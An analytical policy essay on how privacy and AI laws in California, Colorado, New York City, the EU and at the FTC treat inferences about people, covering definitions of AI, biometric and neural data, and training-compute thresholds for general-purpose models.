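Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped to draft the privacy law, was one of the sharpest critics. He thought the 630 public comments gave opponents a blueprint for challenging the rules in court. Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) lists his worries, including that the rules might violate free speech by compelling companies to write risk assessments and notices, and by restricting advertising. The board did not vote on his request for a report on these problems, but staff agreed to look into the free-speech questions.

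Unions and privacy groups defended the drafts. The *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), hosted by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out that many of the organisations telling the agency to defer to the legislature were also opposing regulation in the legislature.

In May 2025 the board voted unanimously to narrow the rules. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports that agency staff expected the changes to cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and to release 90% of the businesses that the draft would have covered. The board adopted the final text that July. The triggers fared differently:

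| Trigger in the 2024 draft | Decision-making duties | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Kept for fewer decisions | Kept for fewer decisions |
| Profiling at work or in education | Dropped | Kept for listed inferences based on systematic observation |
| Profiling in public places | Dropped | Kept only for listed inferences based on presence in sensitive places |
| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Dropped | Dropped |

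The agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence, as CalChamber had demanded. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the rules may apply to personal information processed by AI whether or not they mention AI. California was therefore more willing to give up a term based on technique than to give up inference.

### The inferences that still count in California

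In two situations, the agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require a company to assess the risks before using automated processing "to infer or extrapolate" certain things about people, including their intelligence, health, economic situation, reliability and behaviour.

A company needs an assessment if it infers traits by systematically observing job applicants, employees, contractors, students or applicants to an educational programme. For example, an employer would need one if it analysed recordings of its staff's calls to estimate their reliability. A company also needs an assessment if it infers traits from someone's presence in a sensitive place, such as a hospital, pharmacy, food pantry, union office or place of worship. Companies that only deliver goods or drive people to such places are exempt.

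The agency said it kept these triggers because people may not expect the inferences. Employees may not realise that workplace software draws conclusions about their health, for example, and patients may not realise that someone tracks their clinic visits to guess which treatments interest them. The agency said it made most of the cuts to "simplify implementation" and might revisit several definitions later. People's expectations do not fully explain which triggers it kept, since few of Target's customers expected a pregnancy score either. The remaining triggers cover a limited set of relationships and places, whereas a trigger for behavioural advertising would have reached a large part of the economy.

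The "significant decision" trigger depends on how the technology is used. The final definition covers decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. It no longer includes insurance, criminal justice or essential goods, and it expressly excludes advertising. For the decision-making duties to apply, the technology must also replace human judgement, or the company must use its output without meaningful human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

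*Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (Privacy Daily, 2025) quotes Swati Chintala of TechEquity, an advocacy group, warning that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage" by claiming that its software does not substantially replace human decisions. She was commenting on the narrower definition the board was then considering. A purely nominal reviewer does not satisfy the three-part test, but an inspector would need to know what reviewers actually do. The inference-based trigger for workers is harder to avoid this way because it applies to automated processing whether or not a manager makes the final decision.

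However, it brings a much lighter duty. If software scores an employee's reliability and the score goes to an attentive manager, the employee has no right under these rules to opt out. The employer must only weigh the risks against the benefits, write a report, and send the agency a count of its assessments, the categories of data involved and an executive's statement under penalty of perjury. If the agency demands the full report, the employer has 30 days to provide it. Board member Brandie Nonnecke worried that businesses could end up "writing the exam by which they're graded", LAist reports.

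A pregnancy score that a retailer calculated from purchases would fall outside both inference-based triggers, because the customer is neither a worker nor a student and the score does not depend on where she went. The retailer would probably need a risk assessment anyway, because the regulations also require one for sensitive personal information, including information "collected and analyzed" about health. Selling the score, or sharing it for advertising across different companies' websites, would also require an assessment. Dropping the advertising trigger therefore mattered most for companies that target their own customers using ordinary data.

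California's Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations on 23 September 2025, according to Workplace Privacy Report. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and any processing begun since then requires a risk assessment. Companies have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that was already under way, and must send their first submissions to the agency by 1 April 2028. The duties for significant decisions apply from 1 January 2027.

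### Colorado's sensitive data inferences

Colorado regulates inferred traits more directly, in rules that its attorney general made under the Colorado Privacy Act. Since July 2023 the rules have covered "sensitive data inferences", which a company makes from personal data and uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. These inferences count as sensitive data, so the company normally needs the person's consent. Browsing records, for example, become sensitive if a company uses them to infer that someone is gay.

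Like Washington's rule on health data, this trigger is narrower than Article 9 of the GDPR, because a list of vitamin purchases does not meet it until the retailer infers something about a customer's health. This makes it easier for the retailer to tell whether the rule applies, but harder for an outside inspector, because the purchase records alone do not show whether anyone made the inference.

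A company can make such inferences about people over 13 without consent if it meets four conditions. The purpose must be obvious to a reasonable consumer from the context. The company must also delete the data and the inference within 24 hours, not share them with anyone else, and not use them for any other purpose. This allows software to make a temporary inference to provide a service, but not to build a lasting profile.

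In 2024, Colorado passed a separate AI law, the Colorado AI Act, to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It defined AI in nearly the same words as the EU's AI Act, as a system that "infers" how to generate outputs. The Colorado Act never took effect. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), SB 26-189 repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift in focus from the technology towards its real-world effects.

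Colorado's new trigger, like California's, depends on how technology is used, but it reaches further. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision about a person. It applies even when a human makes the decision, as long as the output has more than a trivial influence. Colorado covers insurance and essential government services, which California leaves out, and has no exemption for small companies.

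The law gives little help to someone who disputes what a system inferred about them. After an adverse decision, the organisation must explain what part the technology played, and the person can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that people cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. If a lender rejected an applicant because its software rated her unreliable, she could correct a wrong payment record but not the rating. California's rules on significant decisions generally require a company to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

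SB 26-189 is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but it is less certain how strictly the state will enforce it at first. The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. He said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the attorney general. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and their application, and for a narrower presumption about when technology has materially influenced a decision. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier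 Act in April. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance deadline.

### The FTC's orders against location brokers

The FTC has no statute that mentions inferences, so it relies on its general power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Since 2022 the FTC has used this power against companies that sell location data from mobile phones.

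The FTC's first major case was against Kochava, an Idaho data broker whose records could show visits to clinics and places of worship. A federal judge dismissed the original complaint in May 2023, partly because the data revealed nothing private by itself. A buyer would have had to infer why someone had visited a place, and might have been wrong. The FTC then filed a new complaint alleging that Kochava also sold profiles that included people's ethnicity and religious and political affiliations. This made harm easier to show, because buyers would not have to infer those traits themselves. The judge let the new complaint proceed in February 2024.

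In January 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with another broker, InMarket, which had sorted people into about 2,000 audiences for advertisers, including "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". The settlement prohibits InMarket from selling any product that categorises or targets people using sensitive location data. The FTC reached a similar settlement with X-Mode, a broker that had picked out visitors to certain medical offices for a clinical research company.

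In two settlements announced in December 2024, the FTC went further in treating the inference as the harm. It accused Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive inferences, including lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or religion. It accused Mobilewalla of unfairly sorting people by sensitive characteristics, including into an audience of pregnant women.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, supported the charges about selling location data without consent but dissented from those about inferences and categories. He argued that the law restricts how a company obtains such data but does not limit what it may conclude from data it obtained lawfully. He became the agency's chair the following month. The orders bind only the companies that agreed to them, and no court had tested the theory behind the inference charges in those cases.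 The orders are therefore weak precedent for an inference-based trigger, but they show that a regulator can write an enforceable one when the company labels its own inferences and sells them.

### The free-speech objection

Ferguson's argument concerned the FTC's powers. A similar argument based on the First Amendment would restrict legislatures too. If a company lawfully knows what a customer bought, a law that bars it from concluding that she is pregnant, or from telling an advertiser so, may violate the amendment's protection of speech.

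The leading case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies turned these into reports on doctors' prescribing habits, which drug manufacturers used to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them to market drugs, unless the doctor consented. The Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" under the First Amendment. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer considered the law ordinary regulation of commerce.

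Read broadly, *Sorrell* requires the state to justify any restriction on drawing or selling inferences as it would a restriction on speech. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer argued in *Is Data Speech?* (2014) that the First Amendment should protect data generally because it covers the creation of knowledge. Her argument would extend to inferences, since an inference is something a company has learned.

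Neil Richards, another legal scholar, replied in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015) that *Sorrell* was about a law that singled out particular speakers and messages. Vermont let researchers and others use the same records but kept them from drug marketers, whose message it disliked. The Court suggested that Vermont's case would have been stronger had it allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, as federal medical privacy rules do. Richards also warned that if all commercial use of data were speech, much ordinary business regulation would become suspect.

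An earlier case, *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), supports him. A federal appeals court upheld a ban on selling marketing lists that a credit bureau had compiled from people's credit files. The court gave the lists less First Amendment protection because they concerned private matters. But the ruling came ten years before *Sorrell*, so its current weight is uncertain.

The objection is strongest against a law that bans a particular inference only when advertisers use it, because such a law resembles Vermont's. Regulators who narrow a rule to reduce its burden can therefore make it look more like discrimination between speakers. California's surviving triggers largely avoid this problem because they depend on a person's location or relationship to the company, and apply regardless of what the company wants to say. Rules on hiring or lending are even safer, because refusing someone a job or a loan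 is not speech.

Mactaggart's concern about compelled speech is different because it applies even if the company may draw any inference it likes. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because it in effect forced them to give opinions on other people's speech. The court suggested that requiring a company to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. An assessment of how an employer infers its workers' health is closer to such a report, because it describes the employer's own use of data.

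## What happens to rules that name a technique or a sensor?

The GDPR and most American rules on inferred traits apply whatever method produced the inference. Other laws cover a system only if its developers used certain techniques, or only if its conclusions come from a certain kind of data, such as a recording of someone's voice. The European Union first tried to define AI with a list of techniques and dropped the list during negotiations, but the definition it adopted still depends on technique more than its wording suggests.

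### The AI Act's list of techniques

According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software whose developers had used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and which generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. The annex had three entries: machine learning; approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge; and statistical approaches, together with Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The Commission wanted a list so that firms could tell whether the law covered them. The proposal would have allowed it to update the list without new legislation.

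The Commission did not intend to regulate conventional software, but the third entry could have covered much of it, since sales forecasts use statistics and route planners use search. In December 2022 the Council removed the annex from its version. It narrowed the definition to systems developed through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the aim was to distinguish AI easily from simpler software. In June 2023 Parliament also removed the annex, but named no techniques in its place. Its definition stayed close to the one used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and left the line between AI and other software unclear.

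The OECD revised its definition during these negotiations, adding that an AI system "infers" how to generate outputs. The final Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words and names no technique in the definition itself. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) calls the definition "technology-neutral".

That description is hard to reconcile with Recital 12, which explains the definition. The recital lists two kinds of techniques that make inference possible, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the same two the Council had kept. In its 2025 guidelines on the definition, the European Commission calls these "AI techniques" and treats their use as part of the test. So two of the three entries in the original annex survive in the recital. They are broad enough to cover a new way of training neural networks without an amendment. But according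 to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), software that follows only rules written by people falls outside the definition, even if it is complex and its use carries high risks.

This limits the Act's rule on profiling, because only an AI system can be high-risk. Suppose a welfare office scores claimants' honesty with a program that adds up points from a table its officials wrote. The office is profiling the claimants under the GDPR, but its program is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, because it does not meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

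### What the Commission's guidelines exclude

The guidelines describe four groups of software that may fall outside the definition although they can infer "in a narrow manner":

- systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation;
- basic data processing, such as a database query that finds everyone who bought a product last month;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by preset rules;
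- simple prediction, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Few people would want the Act to cover these examples. But the guidelines also mention linear and logistic regression in the first group, as well-established methods. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system* also lists linear regression among the excluded tools. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome by giving each factor a weight, which it learns from past cases. A bank might use an applicant's income, debts and missed payments to predict whether she will repay a loan. *What Is an AI System, Actually?*, a legal commentator's newsletter, calls the method a workhorse of credit scoring and underwriting. If it is excluded, many banking and insurance systems could escape the Act even though their use is on the high-risk list.

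The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reads the same paragraphs the opposite way. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that regression is excluded only when it serves to improve optimisation. The guidelines distinguish software that adjusts its computational performance from software that adjusts its "decision making models", and a regression used to decide who receives public benefits is the second kind. The Commission's examples favour this reading. Its examples of the first kind concern weather, physics and satellite bandwidth. Elsewhere, the guidelines classify fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI, and logistic regression is a common choice for that task. Still, a lender's lawyers could defend either position. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

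The guidelines also use two tests that have little to do with how a system works. Under the first, many years of use are one indication that software is only basic data processing. ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre", since the age of a method does not affect what it does to anyone. The second excludes a machine-learning system if a "basic statistical learning rule" could match its performance.

The performance test could have odd results for tools that make predictions about people, because these are often not much more accurate than simple formulas. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a formula based only on a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The two were about equally accurate. If such a formula counts as a basic rule, a supplier could argue that its product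 is not AI because it predicts no better than the formula, even though weak predictions about defendants need regulation as much as strong ones. The argument might fail, because the Commission's own examples are even simpler than this formula, and most are averages.

The guidelines are also unclear about hand-written rules. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though the systems' knowledge came from doctors and not from learning on data. The guidelines list "sorting, searching, matching" among the operations such systems use to reason, but a few pages later they exclude databases that sort and filter. A developer who encodes a doctor's advice as a long series of if-then rules could find support for classifying the system as AI or for excluding it.

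In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?* (2025), Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and bioengineers in Pisa, tried to apply the guidelines to a robotic leg. Part of the leg's control software uses a model trained on data from healthy people. Another part could detect contact with the ground by checking whether a signal passes a threshold that a person has set. The group considered the threshold rule-based and therefore outside the definition. They found the exclusion for basic data processing "tautological", because it amounts to saying that systems that use no AI techniques are not AI systems, but they thought the examples made its meaning reasonably clear. Unlike ICCL, they saw no difficulty in the exclusion for optimisation. They concluded that some of the guidelines' terms increase the legal uncertainty that the guidelines were meant to reduce.

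### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City had trouble defining automated decision systems even before it began regulating them. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a task force that the city council created in 2017 to examine the city's own use of these systems. One agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its 18 months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems the city should oversee.

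The council's later law on hiring, Local Law 144 of 2021, combines a list of techniques with a test of how the tool is used. It covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results every year for candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

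The list of techniques is very broad, but the department's rules narrowed the law. A computer must at least partly identify the tool's inputs and how much each one matters, which excludes a points table written by a recruiter. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three situations in which a tool "substantially assists" a decision: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives a candidate's score exactly as much weight as her interview is therefore outside the law.

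*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the labour market.

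The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output, so two employers with identical software can have different obligations, and an employer can change its own by revising its hiring procedure. Outsiders cannot see how much weight the output gets, so they cannot tell which employers violated the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

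The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. A rule of thumb in American employment practice is that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits fell below that level, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the test. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a bad result could help someone sue the employer under other laws, so employers have a good reason to conclude that their tools are not covered.

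In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

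All 32 companies had already published audits, so even a careful review of them would have missed the main gap. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the companies' names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department did not check companies that had decided the law did not apply to them. It replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Its approach may be changing under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement, including over algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

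Local Law 144 is weaker evidence against naming techniques than it first appears. The study could not establish which part of the definition employers relied on, but some told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is an argument about how the tools are used rather than about their technique. The law's main weakness is that coverage depends on how the employer makes its decisions, which the employer assesses for itself. A law that covered every machine-learning tool used in hiring would have been harder to avoid, though employers could still have switched to hand-written scoring rules.

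### When an inference counts only if it comes from the body

Some rules cover conclusions about people, but only when those conclusions come from a particular kind of data. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, for example, apply only when the input is biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of walking.

The Act bans systems that use biometric data to deduce an individual's race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Other biometric categorisation by sensitive traits is high-risk, which in practice means ethnic origin, health and genetic data. The Act also bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and treats emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission gives examples of what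 these two high-risk entries cover:

| System | Input | Conclusion | High-risk under these entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport cameras | Walk and face | Ethnic origin | Yes |
| Medical tool | Walk | Stage of a disease | Yes |
| Personalised advertising | Keystrokes | Gender | No: gender is not a sensitive trait under the GDPR |
| Content moderation | Text and pictures | Extreme political content | No: the input is not biometric |
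| Call centre | Customer's voice | Anger | Yes |
| Video game | Face, posture and gaze | Frustration | Yes |
| Car safety | Face, posture and gaze | Drowsiness | No: fatigue is a physical state |

The game and the car use the same input and differ only in what they infer from it. The Commission says a provider cannot avoid the rule by claiming that its system detects an angry "attitude" rather than anger. A system that counts how often a newsreader smiles is not performing emotion recognition unless it uses the smiles to decide whether she is happy.

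Tying a rule to the data source causes stranger results. Biometric categorisation does not include sorting people by clothes or accessories, and the Commission's examples include scarves and crosses. The Act would ban a camera system that deduced a woman's religion from the shape of her face, but it would not treat one that deduced it from her headscarf as biometric categorisation. The headscarf is probably better evidence, so the Act would regulate the more accurate system less. The GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data would still apply to both.

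The distinction between the ban and the high-risk entry is also very fine. A system that deduces a passenger's race from her face is prohibited, but one that deduces her ethnic origin is allowed if it meets the high-risk requirements. The guidelines do not explain how to tell race from ethnic origin, and the same software might fall under either rule depending on how its provider names the categories.

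Whether the rules cover a companion chatbot can depend on the kind of input it analyzes. The Commission notes that language-based companions are not specifically classified as high-risk, but that one might be if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. If a user typed that she had been crying all week, and the companion replied with sympathy and recorded that she was depressed, the emotion-recognition entry would not apply. If she said the same thing in a voice call and the system inferred her sadness from her tone, the entry could apply, even though her words were better evidence of how she felt than her tone was.

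A company might use this difference to avoid the rule. A call centre could convert its calls to text and have a language model look for anger in the transcripts. It would lose the information in customers' tone, but it would probably no longer be inferring emotions from biometric data. The same method might get round the ban on inferring emotions at work. That ban does not mention biometric data, but in separate guidelines on prohibited practices the Commission interprets it as limited to such data, so it does not cover analysing what employees write. An employer who used the results to evaluate staff could still come under the Act's high-risk rules on employment.

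### Neural data

California made a similar distinction in 2024, when it amended its privacy act to add neural data to the list of sensitive personal information. The data must come from measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system and must be "not inferred from nonneural information". As with other sensitive data in California, people can limit a company's use of neural data only if the company infers characteristics from it, so this right depends on both a sensor and an inference.

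Suppose an online course offers students a headband that uses electrodes to estimate whether they are paying attention. The electrode readings are neural data. If the course instead estimates attention with a webcam that tracks their eyes, the estimate is not neural data, even if it is more accurate, because it is inferred from non-neural information. Other parts of the privacy act may still protect the estimate, since an inference used to build a profile is personal information.

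A rule's coverage also depends on which part of the body it names. Some wristbands let people control a computer by detecting the electrical signals that nerves send to the hand muscles. California's definition probably includes those signals because it mentions the peripheral nervous system. Connecticut's definition, passed in 2025, probably excludes them because it mentions only the central nervous system.

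Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany argue in *Beyond Neural Data* (2024) that laws should not single out neural data, because fitness trackers and virtual-reality headsets can also reveal mental states through signals such as heart rate and eye movements. They propose protecting "cognitive biometric data", which includes neural data and other measurements of the body from which someone could infer what a person thinks, feels or intends. In their view, the threat to mental privacy depends much more on what a company can learn than on which sensor it uses.

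Their proposal would treat the headband and the webcam alike, and manufacturers could not avoid it by switching sensors. But it would be harder to apply. Almost any smartwatch records a heart rate, from which someone could try to infer stress. If the possibility of such an inference were enough, the rule would cover a runner's pace log along with a device sold to monitor employees' moods. Applying the rule only when a company actually makes the inference would solve that problem, but an inspector would then have to find out what the company does with the data. The term still refers to measurements of the body, so it would probably not cover a chatbot that infers depression from what someone types.

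California's exclusion also has a reasonable purpose. The legislature wanted to regulate devices that read the nervous system, and a definition that included every guess about a state of mind would have covered much of the advertising industry. Without the exclusion, a shop that guessed from browsing records that a customer was anxious might count as holding neural data.

### The case for naming a technique or a sensor

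A firm usually knows whether its product contains a microphone, but it may not know everything a model could conclude from a recording. O'Shaughnessy points out that definitions based on specific technical traits are more legally precise, and that excluding simple calculations makes a rule easier to enforce and comply with. The history of the AI Act shows that the precision depends on the trait. The term "statistical approaches" gave firms little certainty, and the Commission's attempt to exclude old or simple methods has led readers to interpret the same paragraph in opposite ways. "Voice" and "face" are much clearer, and their meanings have not changed as models improved.

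Sensors are also easy to check for. Without access to the model, an inspector can open a headset and find the electrodes, or look at an app's permissions to see whether it requests the camera. An inspector has no similarly quick way to check compliance with Colorado's rule on sensitive data inferences. The advantage is smaller when a company sends old recordings to a model on someone else's servers, because there is no device to inspect. An inspector who finds a microphone also can't tell from it whether the software judges a caller's mood or only writes down her words.

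Some risks are specific to one method or one kind of data. O'Shaughnessy notes that complex machine-learning systems can fail unexpectedly in conditions that differ from their training data, and that their reasoning may be impossible to explain in simple terms. A hand-written points table has both problems to a lesser degree. In its draft guidelines, the Commission expresses serious doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't always express them the same way. If faces are poor evidence of feelings, a rule against inferring feelings from faces addresses the actual problem. People also have less control over their face and walk than over what they write to a chatbot, because they cannot easily change them or hide them in public.

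None of this justifies ignoring the same harm when it has another source. O'Shaughnessy recommends that regulators start with a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target a harm that a particular kind of system introduces. By that standard, the case for special rules on biometric data is fairly good, provided other rules cover the same conclusions when they are drawn from text. The case for leaving hand-written rules and old statistics out of the AI Act is weaker where the software evaluates people. When the United Kingdom cancelled school examinations in 2020 because of the pandemic, regulators calculated grades from teachers' assessments and historical data, using decades-old statistical methods. Students and parents objected that the results were unfair and opaque, and senior officials resigned. Evaluating what students have learned is a high-risk use under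 the AI Act, but a school system using a similar formula today could argue that it was not using AI.

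## What do compute and capability thresholds catch, and what profiling do they miss?

One chapter of the AI Act regulates general-purpose models by their capability, measured mainly by training compute, rather than by their technique. California and New York have adopted similar thresholds for the most advanced models. A developer can apply these thresholds with a short calculation, so they are much clearer than the Act's definition of an AI system, but they indicate almost nothing about whether a model profiles people.

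### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission chose one. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers this much computation typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. It first proposed a lower figure but raised it because some of the models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits doing research.

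A model trained with less than 10^23 operations still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model trained with more does not count if it can perform only a few. The Commission's examples of models that do not count include ones trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

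Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model legally falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Digital Omnibus left this figure unchanged, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, but not on the basis of the model's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need managing.

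The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, such as the size of the model and of its training data. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users and access to tools. None of the criteria concerns what a model infers about people. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

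California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

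Other legislatures may change this situation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. A draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

### Estimating training computation

For many language models, training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (P) multiplied by the number of training tokens (D):

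C ≈ 6 × P × D

To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each parameter.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just below the lower European threshold. The Commission does not name the model, but Microsoft published the same figures for Phi-3-mini, which can run on a phone. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is enough for a presumption of systemic risk under European law but below the thresholds in the California and New York laws.

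| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10^23? | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's example A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Commission's example C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

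Example C has less than a sixth of example A's parameters and is probably the weaker of the two, but it crosses the lower threshold because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure for example C could be about 0.9 × 10^23, which is below the threshold.

The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total parameter count would give far too high a figure.

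### Arguments for and against counting computation

SB 53 lists criteria for a good threshold. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Training computation does well on all three. Developers can estimate the total in advance, so the Commission expects them to notify it before training ends if they foresee crossing 10^25 operations. Large runs are hard to hide. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and at 40% of their maximum speed, 16,000 chips need about ten weeks to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An inspector could compare a developer's estimate with records of chips, electricity or rented computing time.

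Training computation also roughly tracks a model's general ability. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly found that language models predict text more accurately, in a fairly regular way, as training computation increases. The relationship is looser for any particular skill, and the European Commission itself calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

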